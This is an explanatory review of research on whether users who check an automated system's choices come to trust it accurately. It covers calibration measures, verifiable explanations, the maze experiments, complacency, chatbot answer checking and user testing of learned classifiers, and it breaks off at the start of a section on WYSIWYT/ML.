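# Self-validation of automated systems by end users: does checking an algorithm's choices improve calibrated trust?

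## What does it mean for a user to validate an automated system?

In self-validation, a user tests an automated system's choices against their own judgement, ratings or experience. For example, a user might check the junk folder for real messages that the mail filter has hidden, or override a camera's automatic exposure for one picture and compare the results. Such systems adjust themselves by an adaptation rule, which changes what the system does for a particular user or situation. A developer may have written the rule, or software may have learned it from data, but the user did not write it and usually cannot read it. The verifying signal is whatever the user consults to decide whether a choice was right, such as a known outcome, a judgement, a rating or a feeling.

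Interest in such checks grew out of a long record of people trusting machines too much or too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, opens with an Airbus A320 whose pilots did not step in as the autopilot crashed it, and with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. It also describes paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so gave up much of the benefit. Self-validation is meant to give users a more accurate picture of what a system can do, a goal that is easy to confuse with making them more comfortable with it.

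Suppose a chat assistant answers some questions briefly and others at length. An adaptation rule picks the length based on the wording of the question and the user's earlier messages, and the user rates from 1 to 7 how well each answer served them. The choice of length is right if it serves the user's purpose better than the other length would have. The user sees only one of the two possible answers and can't compare them directly, so the rating has to act as the verifying signal. An experimenter could do better by producing both answers and measuring what people can do with each. This would supply the ground truth, which is the correct choice, known independently of both user and system.

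### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the observable behaviour of using or following what the system produces. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. For example, a user in a hurry may read the brief answer and move on, even while thinking that the assistant picks lengths badly.

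Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the system actually performs. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse; distrust falls short of them and leads to disuse. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, put it most plainly when they call calibration the accuracy of the trust judgement. It follows that a rise in trust can be good or bad news, depending on where the user started and where the truth lies. Suppose the assistant picks the right length for 70% of questions, and three users estimate that figure before and after a month of rating answers. (The numbers are invented, and an estimate of accuracy stands in here for the wider attitude of trust.)

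| User | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change in trust | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 65% | +15 points | 20 points | 5 points |
| Ben | 65% | 90% | +25 points | 5 points | 20 points |
| Carla | 90% | 75% | −15 points | 20 points | 5 points |

Ben's trust rose the most, but he is the only one of the three whose trust became less accurate. Carla's trust fell and became more accurate. An experimenter who recorded only the change in trust would count Ben as a success and Carla as a failure.

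Besides the overall level of trust, Lee and See describe resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A user whose trust is highly specific might accept the assistant's choice of length but doubt its arithmetic, or accept its choices on recipes but be wary of those on tax.

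### How researchers measure them

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort measures of trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological. Self-report usually means a questionnaire. The most widely used is the Trust in Automation Scale, in which people rate twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "The system is dependable", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the scale on 270 people who read a short description of an AI application that had worked well or badly. For a virtual assistant that helps people choose a phone plan, mean trust was 5.03 when its earlier advice had been good and 3.38 when it had been poor. The scale therefore responds to performance, but the two are measured in different units, so we cannot tell whether a score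 of 5.03 is too much trust in an assistant that is right seven times in ten. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, warns that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgement.

This problem is common in research on trust calibration. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller surveyed 96 publications in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (2023) and found that the most common method was to compare trust in a more reliable system with trust in a less reliable one. Experimenters infer calibration if people trust the better system more, but people can rank two systems correctly and still overestimate both. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because a reader who doesn't know how good the system was can't judge whether the extra trust was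 deserved.

A more direct method is to ask people how likely the system is to be right and compare their estimates with the truth. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with 301 people and three language models of the time (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o). Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answer, in most cases with an explanation, and gave the probability that the answer was correct. Steyvers and colleagues then computed two scores. Expected calibration error sorts the estimates into bands, takes the gap in each band between the average estimate and the share of answers that were actually correct, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands that hold more answers:

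expected calibration error = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average estimate − share correct|

The other score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect discrimination. Both scores are necessary because a user who says "70%" about every answer, when 70% of the answers are correct, has a calibration error of zero but hasn't separated the correct answers from the incorrect ones. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

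Measuring appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, requires a different count. In the usual experiment, people decide, see the system's advice, and decide again. Suppose a user says which answer length would be better for each of 100 questions, sees the assistant's choice each time, and may then switch. One user might always adopt the assistant's choice, while another adopts it only in some cases.

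| Before any switch | Questions | Right in the end, always follows | Right in the end, selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and assistant both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| User wrong, assistant right | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| User right, assistant wrong | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 81 |

These two users have nearly the same final accuracy, but they differ on two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Relative AI reliance, or the rate of correct following, is how often a user who is initially wrong switches to the right answer when the system is right. The first user does so in 30 of 30 cases and the selective user in 24 of 30 (80%). Relative self-reliance, or the rate of correct overriding, is how often a user who is initially right keeps that answer when the system is wrong. The first user does so in none of 10 cases and the selective user in 7 of 10.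 Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported final accuracy, 10 reported the rate of correct following and 9 reported the rate of correct overriding.

Both rates exclude the 60 questions on which user and assistant agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experimental paper by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, explains that without an initial disagreement, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the system. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, describes a simpler and common practice of calculating the percentage of all correct advice that people follow and the percentage of all incorrect advice that they ignore. By this measure, the selective user ignores only 7 of 20 wrong choices, or 35%, because the total includes the 10 questions on which both user and assistant were wrong. The same behaviour can therefore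 look like good or poor overriding, depending on the denominator.

None of these rates can be calculated in ordinary use of the assistant, because the user sees the answer without first committing to a length. Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to attitude. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people may hand a task to a machine simply to save themselves work.

### Why users cannot report their own calibration

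A convenient way to find out whether users' trust is well calibrated would be to ask them. Rehman (2026) did this in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a survey of 342 people in South Korea. Each participant thought of one AI system they had used and rated, among other things, whether their trust matched its performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. Those who trusted their system more also felt better calibrated (standardised coefficient 0.631), and those who felt better calibrated reported relying on it more (0.600).

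Rehman did not measure how well the systems performed or record which systems people had in mind, and acknowledges that the answers therefore capture perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration. People who trust a system may simply be confident in their trust, even when it is excessive. Careful users would have the same problem, because they can compare their trust only with what they believe about the system's performance, and their trust rests on that same belief. Ben, who thinks the assistant is right 90% of the time and trusts it to that degree, would honestly report a perfect match. He would need evidence beyond his own belief to discover the 20-point error.

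### Grading by outcome and grading by strategy

The definition of appropriate reliance given above judges each decision by its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and considers it a poor standard. Suppose an AI adviser predicts repayment for two loan applications with identical details, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the outcome standard, following the advice was appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second, though nothing distinguished them when the lender had to decide.

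They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following the system is appropriate when it is *expected* to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, an unsure person should follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. The expectation can be based on past performance alone or also on the details of the case. Experienced photographers, for example, leave a camera on automatic exposure most of the time but override it in snow, where they know it tends to err.

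The argument is persuasive as a standard for judging people, and it changes how we should interpret the figures for the two users above. The user who always followed the assistant had an overriding rate of zero. If that user could not tell the assistant's bad choices from its good ones, always following was the best strategy available, because it yielded 80 right answers, against 60 for the user alone. A low overriding rate can result from blind trust or from having no basis for judging the assistant's choices, and we cannot tell which from the rate alone.

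Judging reliance by the user's strategy also has a drawback, because expected performance can't be observed directly and someone has to estimate it, usually from past outcomes. Fok and Weld acknowledge that a person with poor estimates of relative accuracy can follow the strategy faithfully and do worse as a result. The strategy is therefore useful only to a user with calibrated trust, meaning a fairly accurate idea of how often the assistant is right.

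### What a user may check

The simplest thing to check is a single answer. For example, when an assistant gives a train's departure time, the user can look at the timetable. Fok and Weld use "verification" to mean determining whether a candidate answer is correct, and they argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make verification possible. This kind of check tests the answer's content and may reveal nothing about the adaptation, such as whether the answer is the right length.

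If the assistant picks the right length 70% of the time, three choices in ten will be wrong even though the rule is performing as described, so no single error refutes the rule. To check it, the user needs either a record of many choices or a description of the rule itself. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that trust rests on: what the automation does (performance), how it operates (process), and why it was built (purpose). A tally of ratings is performance information, while a statement that the assistant gives brief answers to any question under ten words is process information. Reading that statement might expose a flaw that the user's own questions never triggered.

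An adaptation may also affect how the user feels. For example, the varying lengths might leave them less tired or better able to concentrate. The user cannot verify this from a timetable. They would have to know how they would have felt at the same time without the adaptation, and they cannot experience both conditions at once.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, doubt that calibration is the right idea for looser problems of this sort. They argue that calibration requires a way to judge whether an output is correct and a reference point that stays fixed. An AI system may change its user's preferences, and with them the benchmark the user judges it by. For example, someone who has received long answers for six months may have come to like them. One reply is to fix the question in advance, for instance by asking whether average ratings are higher in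 weeks with the adaptation than in weeks without it. That question has a definite answer, so the user's trust can be compared with it. Benk and Sokol would probably object, with some reason, that this replaces the user's real problem with a tidier one. The tidier question still seems worth asking, as long as nobody takes its answer to show whether the adaptation is good for the user.

### Random error and bias in the verifying signal

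A check is no better than the signal behind it, and a signal can go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. For the assistant:

rating = how well the answer served + bias + random error

Random error in a user's ratings averages out over many checks, but bias does not, because it shifts ratings in one direction. Random error arises when the user is tired one evening and cheerful the next, misreads a paragraph, or taps 5 instead of 6. These errors raise some ratings and lower others, so their influence shrinks at a predictable rate as the record grows.

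Suppose brief and long answers serve equally well, but the user gives long ones an extra half point because they look thorough. Random variation may hide the half point in ten ratings of each length, but it will stand out in a thousand, and the user will conclude with great confidence that long answers are better. The user would then give undeserved credit to a rule that favoured long answers. A user who instead adds a point to every answer will overrate the assistant as a whole, but can still compare the two lengths fairly because the extra point cancels out.

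Steyvers and colleagues found a bias towards length in their second experiment, which varied the length of the explanations. People judged answers with longer explanations more likely to be correct, but the added length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only an answer and a phrase expressing the model's confidence. These people were judging correctness, and ratings of usefulness might behave differently. But the user in the running example is testing the length of answers, so a similar bias in the ratings would affect the result.

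## When do people check a single answer, and does checking help?

Many studies of AI advice, including work by Steyvers and colleagues, have found that explanations can raise people's confidence without helping them spot wrong answers. Fok and Weld argue that this happens because explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. An explanation may describe accurately and clearly how the system reached its answer, yet leave the person unable to tell whether the answer is right.

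Their demanding standard for success is complementary performance, where a person and an AI adviser together do better than either would alone. If the AI is better than the person at the task, anything that makes the person follow it more often will raise the person's score, but following alone can never make the pair do better than the AI.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI says whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only the answer must either accept it blindly or solve the maze, in which case the advice has saved no work. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. They can then accept the answers whose paths cross no walls and work on the remaining mazes themselves. This way, the person and the AI can do better together than either does alone, even when the AI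 is less accurate than the person.

Fok and Weld calculate how far this can go in an image-labelling task. Avery labels 80% of images correctly and the AI only 10%, but Avery can always tell when the AI is right. Avery accepts the AI's label in those cases and works alone in the rest:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Even a very poor adviser therefore adds two percentage points. Blake, who is right 50% of the time when working alone, reaches 55%. The calculation assumes that checking takes no time or effort and never leads to a mistake, and that the AI is no more likely to be right on images that Avery and Blake find easy than on the others.

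Fok and Weld compare the maze with NP-complete problems, whose solutions are quick to check but seem hard to find. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Nobody knows a method that finds such a colouring quickly for every large network, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking once at each link. The comparison is loose because mazes are not hard for computers, but a person searching a large maze by eye takes much longer to find a path than to follow one.

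Even the maze allows only a one-sided check. A legal path proves that the answer is yes, but a path through a wall does not prove that the answer is no, because there may be a legal path elsewhere. A small change to the question can remove most of the benefit. Suppose the maze has three exits and the person must say which has the shortest route. A single drawn path now proves little, since another exit could be closer. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve the problem. It would do so only if the person could assume that each path was the shortest to its exit, because seeing that a path is legal does not rule out a shorter one.

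Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer helps people check some answers but not others. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough. But an AI that wrongly classifies a film review as positive might highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects, and a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss the reviewer's conclusion that the film was terrible. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation lets people verify the answer before they have to decide, because the outcome is in the future and depends partly on chance.

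### How well the theory fits earlier studies

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier research, on tasks ranging from stock prices to trivia questions. They judged that the explanations made verification possible in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not.

The remaining three comparisons, which Fok and Weld mark with a star, fit the claim about explanations less clearly. They involved judging the sentiment of reviews, solving logic problems and classifying images. People who saw explanations outperformed both the AI and people working alone, even though the explanations did not allow verification. But people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did too, so it is unclear whether the explanations contributed anything. These results are compatible with the claim, but they also show that people can achieve complementary performance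 without verification. A confidence score can be enough if it tends to be low when the AI is wrong, because people then know when to rely on themselves.

This record is good evidence for the theory, though weaker than the tidy split suggests. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. The tasks also differed in other ways. Four of the five successes involved answering questions from text or general knowledge, and the fifth was a maze, while many of the failures involved predicting human behaviour or prices. An experiment that changes only the difficulty of checking is a better test.

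### What a check costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They started from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the answer. Explanations should therefore help most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

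Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI suggested an answer. The experimenters simulated the AI and set its accuracy at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it. The main measure was overreliance, defined as the percentage of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted. As Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted, the highlighting made no detectable difference in small mazes (10 by 10 squares), because people could easily find the exit themselves, and it reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50). They had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes (25 by 25) but did not find a clear one. The estimate was 0.92 on the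 scale of their statistical model, with a 95% credible interval from −0.31 to 2.08. The estimate for large mazes was 1.74, so the medium result is compatible both with no effect and with one as big as in the large mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough. This may be right, but people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones, so there was some overreliance to reduce.

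In the second experiment, some participants received the path as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to map onto the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than participants who saw the highlighted path, in both medium and large mazes. In an exploratory analysis, the written directions were no better than no explanation. Both formats describe the whole path, so in principle they allow the same check. The difference in overreliance therefore suggests that being able to check an answer helps little if checking takes too much effort.

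The third experiment made the AI's mistakes obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, but the result suggests that people rarely follow advice they know is wrong. In the fourth experiment, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. The bonus did not make the answers easier to verify, so motivation evidently matters too.

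The last experiment measured how much participants valued the explanations. Participants chose between solving mazes without an explanation for 100 credits and solving them with one for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

All but the last of these experiments measured behaviour directly against known answers, but their hypotheses concerned only overreliance, meaning the failure to override wrong suggestions. People could avoid overreliance by rejecting every suggestion, so a fall in it does not by itself show better judgement. Accuracy in large mazes also rose with highlighting, which suggests that people did not simply become suspicious of the AI, since general suspicion would have led them to reject many correct suggestions. Participants also had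 an unusually reliable way to check, because the drawn path crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong and never when it was right. Explanations of real AI systems are seldom this reliable, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge.

Their reasoning can be put as a simple rule. Assuming that a check would catch any error, it is worthwhile when

chance that the answer is wrong × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check

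Suppose an assistant gives train times, a wrong time means an hour's wait, and looking at the timetable takes one minute. Checking saves an average of three minutes of waiting if one answer in 20 is wrong, but only 36 seconds, less than the check takes, if one in 100 is wrong. Someone who checks less as a system improves may therefore be acting sensibly. But deciding whether to check requires a fair estimate of the error rate, and a person who has stopped checking gets little new evidence about it.

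### Why people leave checks unused

Automation researchers call it complacency when people monitor or check a system less than the situation requires. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) measured complacency by recording which readings 23 engineering students checked while supervising a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The readings that could confirm or contradict the diagnosis appeared only when a student clicked on them, so the computer could log every check.

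The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail. In training, the aid missed two out of ten faults for one group and worked perfectly for the other. In the test, the group that had experienced misses checked more readings while the aid reported no problem (19 a minute, compared with 14). When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of that group failed to notice, compared with 80% of the other group. By the second miss, the difference had almost disappeared (18% and 22%), presumably because the other group had now experienced a failure too.

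The missed alarms did not make students more careful about diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory used false diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms and had the opposite results. Participants verified diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to have learned to check the function that had failed, which Lee and See would call specific trust.

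Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the experiment where training included false diagnoses, compared with 75% in the experiment where training included missed alarms. Each experiment had only about two dozen participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the difference suggests that a general warning is a poor substitute for experiencing the relevant kind of error.

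Bahner and colleagues found that students' checking of an automated aid's diagnoses was incomplete from the start and did not change detectably over nine correct diagnoses. The test lasted 100 minutes, so it cannot rule out a gradual decline in checking over months of use. In a later experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures had stronger effects than good experience with it. A user whose checking has lapsed might therefore start again after a single visible error, though perhaps only for errors of that kind.

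The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to having other tasks that compete for attention. The students in the spacecraft simulation had two such tasks. According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review also reports that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's advice override other evidence. In the spacecraft experiments, however, checking did improve when training included the right failures.

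People who check more can still miss the error. In the experiment with missed alarms, students who detected the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. But a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had just looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people notice a contradiction and discount it, while others look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's theory, in which verifiability is necessary for an explanation to help but does not guarantee that people will verify successfully. Designers therefore cannot count on an improvement just because they have made the evidence available.

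### Checking the answers of chatbots

People who use chatbots often report that they check the answers. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students and frequent users. About 67% agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it, while 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. Trust and checking were almost unrelated (r = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), whereas people with more trust should report less checking if distrust were the main reason for it. When five people who had given the same response to every item were excluded, the correlation was −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.04), so people with more trust could still be slightly less likely to report checking.

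Pyae interprets checking as a routine compatible with trust. The cost rule above suggests one way this could work. Trust affects how likely people think an error is, but they may still check a trusted answer because a mistake would have serious consequences or because the check is quick. Consistent with this, 68% said they always verify factual content, while only 37% said they always verify creative ideas. However, these figures are people's own accounts of their habits. Pyae did not observe any checks or establish which answers were correct, so the survey cannot show whether people followed good answers and overrode bad ones.

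An interface can also prompt people to check. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over saw screenshots of a chatbot answering questions about travel and sleep. Half saw versions with source labels and a note that the answer might be incomplete, with recommended authoritative sources. This group reported a slightly stronger intention to verify (4.72 versus 4.41 on a 7-point scale). Their intention to rely on the answer did not differ detectably from the other group's, and they rated the chatbot slightly less trustworthy.

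The experiment's one small measure of behaviour was whether people opened an optional panel of source information. In the group with the prompt, 42% opened it, compared with 27% of the others, but after statistical adjustment the difference was compatible with no effect. Although the interface encouraged people to check the answer, opening the panel did not let them verify it, because the source labels were generic ("authoritative source A") and gave them nothing specific to check against.

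Yu and colleagues also report an improvement in trust calibration, but their index is the intention to rely minus the intention to verify, after standardising both. It does not depend on whether the chatbot's answers were correct, so people who verified everything and relied on nothing would get the best score even if the chatbot were always right. The result shows that a prompt can make people somewhat more inclined to check. It does not show whether the prompt helps them follow right answers or override wrong ones, because the experiment did not compare decisions about the two.

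A person can also intend to check, do so, and still get the wrong answer. In *Beyond checking*, a review of research on students who use generative AI, Wei and Shang (2026) treat starting a check, checking well and reaching a justified conclusion as different things to measure. None of the 14 studies they examined in detail measured both whether checks succeeded and whether students then relied appropriately on the answers, as judged by an independent standard. For example, one study logged which of ChatGPT's suggestions 78 translation students accepted, but nobody independently assessed whether the suggestions were good, so we can't tell whether the students were right to accept them.

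Another study in the review did use known errors. Fifteen students completed two tasks containing plausible falsehoods from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, thinking aloud as they checked them. Seven failed the first task despite checking. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 25% to 70%. Wei and Shang warn against generalising from the study, but use it to show that people can check an answer and still not resolve its errors. Some checks consisted of asking the chatbot about its own answer, which may expose an inconsistency but may also produce the same false claim again. In that case the check has the same bias as the answer, and repeating the question does not remove it.

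### Advice split by source

Agreement between two assessments can be equally misleading when both come from the same system. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an experiment where 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model, assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined assessment. Others also saw the two separate ones, which might agree or disagree. Three car experts had established the correct answers.

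Mishra and colleagues expected the split advice to help people notice when they should be careful, especially when the two assessments disagreed. They chose the cars so that the combined advice was correct 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the advice more likely to be right, but participants treated it as if it did.

| Photographs and specifications | Correct advice followed: combined only | Correct advice followed: split | Wrong advice overridden: combined only | Wrong advice overridden: split |
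|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagree | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the assessments agreed, showing them separately made people more willing to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. They followed correct advice 9.2 points more often and overrode wrong advice 12.5 points less often. When the assessments disagreed, showing them separately made almost no difference. These rates measure behaviour, but participants saw the advice before giving any answer, so the rates include cases in which they would have agreed with the AI anyway.

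Someone who looked only at final accuracy might still call the split advice a success. When the assessments agreed, it raised the share of correct decisions by 3.8 points, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong:

0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5 ≈ 3.8

If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, splitting the advice would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points. Across all the cars, splitting the advice raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

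The experiment also tested written explanations, which raised the rate at which participants followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Overall accuracy rose, but Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Participants given both split advice and explanations decided correctly 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI.

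Mishra and colleagues connect these results with Fok and Weld's theory. The separate assessments and the explanations described how the system had reached its advice, but gave people no new way to work out what the car was worth. Participants received no feedback on their decisions, so they could not learn how well agreement or disagreement indicated whether the advice was right. The study therefore leaves open whether people could learn to use disagreement in a system where it does predict errors.

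### Explanations timed to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), a harder case for the theory, varied the help people received according to how much they trusted the AI at that moment. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. In each of 30 problems, participants could revise their first answer after seeing the AI's answer and its stated confidence. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

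People's trust in the AI was strongly related to whether they accepted its answers. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed people an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was low, and one saying why it might be wrong when trust was high. The supporting explanations reduced mistaken rejection, and the opposing ones reduced mistaken acceptance. Inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38%, and accuracy improved by up to 20%. Explanations timed this way can apparently help people both follow correct answers and override wrong ones.

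It is unclear whether these explanations let people verify the answers. They may have worked by persuasion, pushing doubtful people towards the AI and trusting people away from it, or they may have allowed a partial check. For example, a doctor who reads why the symptoms might suggest a different disease can compare the argument with the patient's description and with their own medical knowledge. Fok and Weld allow for such cases, describing verification as a spectrum and recognising that it depends on what the person already knows.

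If an explanation only makes people less willing to accept the AI's answers, people at the same level of trust should accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. If it helps them verify the answers, they should accept fewer wrong answers and reject fewer correct ones. A drop in accepted wrong answers therefore fits either account, while a substantial rise in accuracy is more naturally explained by some verification.

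Srinivasan and Thomason also tried forced pauses, which contain no information about the answer. The pauses reduced mistaken acceptance but not mistaken rejection. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning, because a pause reduces the time people save by accepting an answer at once. It may let them use knowledge they already have, but it gives them no reason to accept a correct answer that they doubt.

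## How can a user test a rule the system has learned?

A user who checks one answer learns little about how the system will handle the next. If a mail program has learned a rule for sorting messages into folders, it will apply that rule to thousands of messages, and the user has time to check perhaps a few dozen. To test the rule, the user must choose which messages to check and infer from them how the program will sort the rest.

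### Why the job falls to the user

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2011) explain in *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* why only the user can test a personalised classifier. A classifier is a program that gives each input a label, such as a folder or a topic. A machine-learning specialist writes the learning algorithm, trains a first version on labelled examples and tests it. The classifier then moves to the user's computer, where it keeps learning from what the user does. Each round of learning in effect produces a new program, which the specialist is no longer there to test.

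The user may also be the only person who knows the right answers. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, give the example of a phone that decides which incoming messages should interrupt its owner. A specialist could run the phone's classifier on the owner's messages but couldn't judge its decisions, because only the owner knows which messages were worth an interruption.

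Many systems already ask users for labels, usually to improve the classifier. In active learning, the system picks the examples whose labels would improve it most and asks the user to supply them. In user testing, the user starts the process, and the examples are selected to expose mistakes so that the user learns where the classifier works and where it doesn't. The same labels can also be used to retrain the classifier, though tests are an inefficient way to teach it. In the user study described below, participants judged about 55 messages in ten minutes, and retraining on their judgments raised the classifier's accuracy by 3%. In another study, participants spent ten minutes listing words and phrases that went with each topic, which raised accuracy by 5%.

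Retraining also makes old test results less useful. Groce and colleagues treat a retrained classifier as a new program and assume no relationship between tests of the old version and tests of the new one. A user who tested the mail program in March may therefore know little about how it behaves in June.

### The origin in spreadsheets

The idea of giving ordinary users a systematic way to test came from research on spreadsheets, because people who write spreadsheet formulas seldom have any training in testing. In *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology*, Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues (2006) mention a faulty formula that inflated the University of Toledo's projected annual revenue by $2.4 million and led to sudden budget cuts. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2003) suggests that people rarely test their finished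 spreadsheets because they are too confident in them. Groce and colleagues, citing other work by Panko, add that this habit can sustain itself, because skipping tests saves time and the errors people happen to notice convince them that they are good at catching errors.

"What You See Is What You Test", or WYSIWYT, uses colour to show which parts of a spreadsheet the user has tested. Fisher and colleagues illustrate it with a spreadsheet that works out whether an order of pens and paper clips stays within budget. At first, every cell with a formula that refers to other cells has a red border. The user looks at the cell that shows whether the order is within budget, decides it is correct for the current order, and clicks a box in its corner. A check mark appears, and the border turns only partly blue because the formula has an "if" with two outcomes and this order used only one. The colour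 also spreads to the cells that supplied the result. If the user later edits a formula, the borders of the affected cells shift back towards red.

*Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) summarises a series of experiments with this method and related tools, mostly on business students. In two controlled experiments, students with the coloured borders tested more of the spreadsheet, repeated fewer tests and made more correct changes than students without them. Cook and colleagues also report that, in all their experiments, people who used the tools had a more appropriate level of confidence about whether their spreadsheets contained errors. This is close to calibrated trust, but the article gives no figures for it, and the confidence was in formulas rather than in a rule that software had learned.

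### From formulas to learned rules

WYSIWYT/ML, Kulesza and colleagues' machine-learning version of WYSIWYT, relies on similarity between cases instead of links between cells, because a learned classifier has no formulas for a user to trace and much of its behaviour comes from its training examples.

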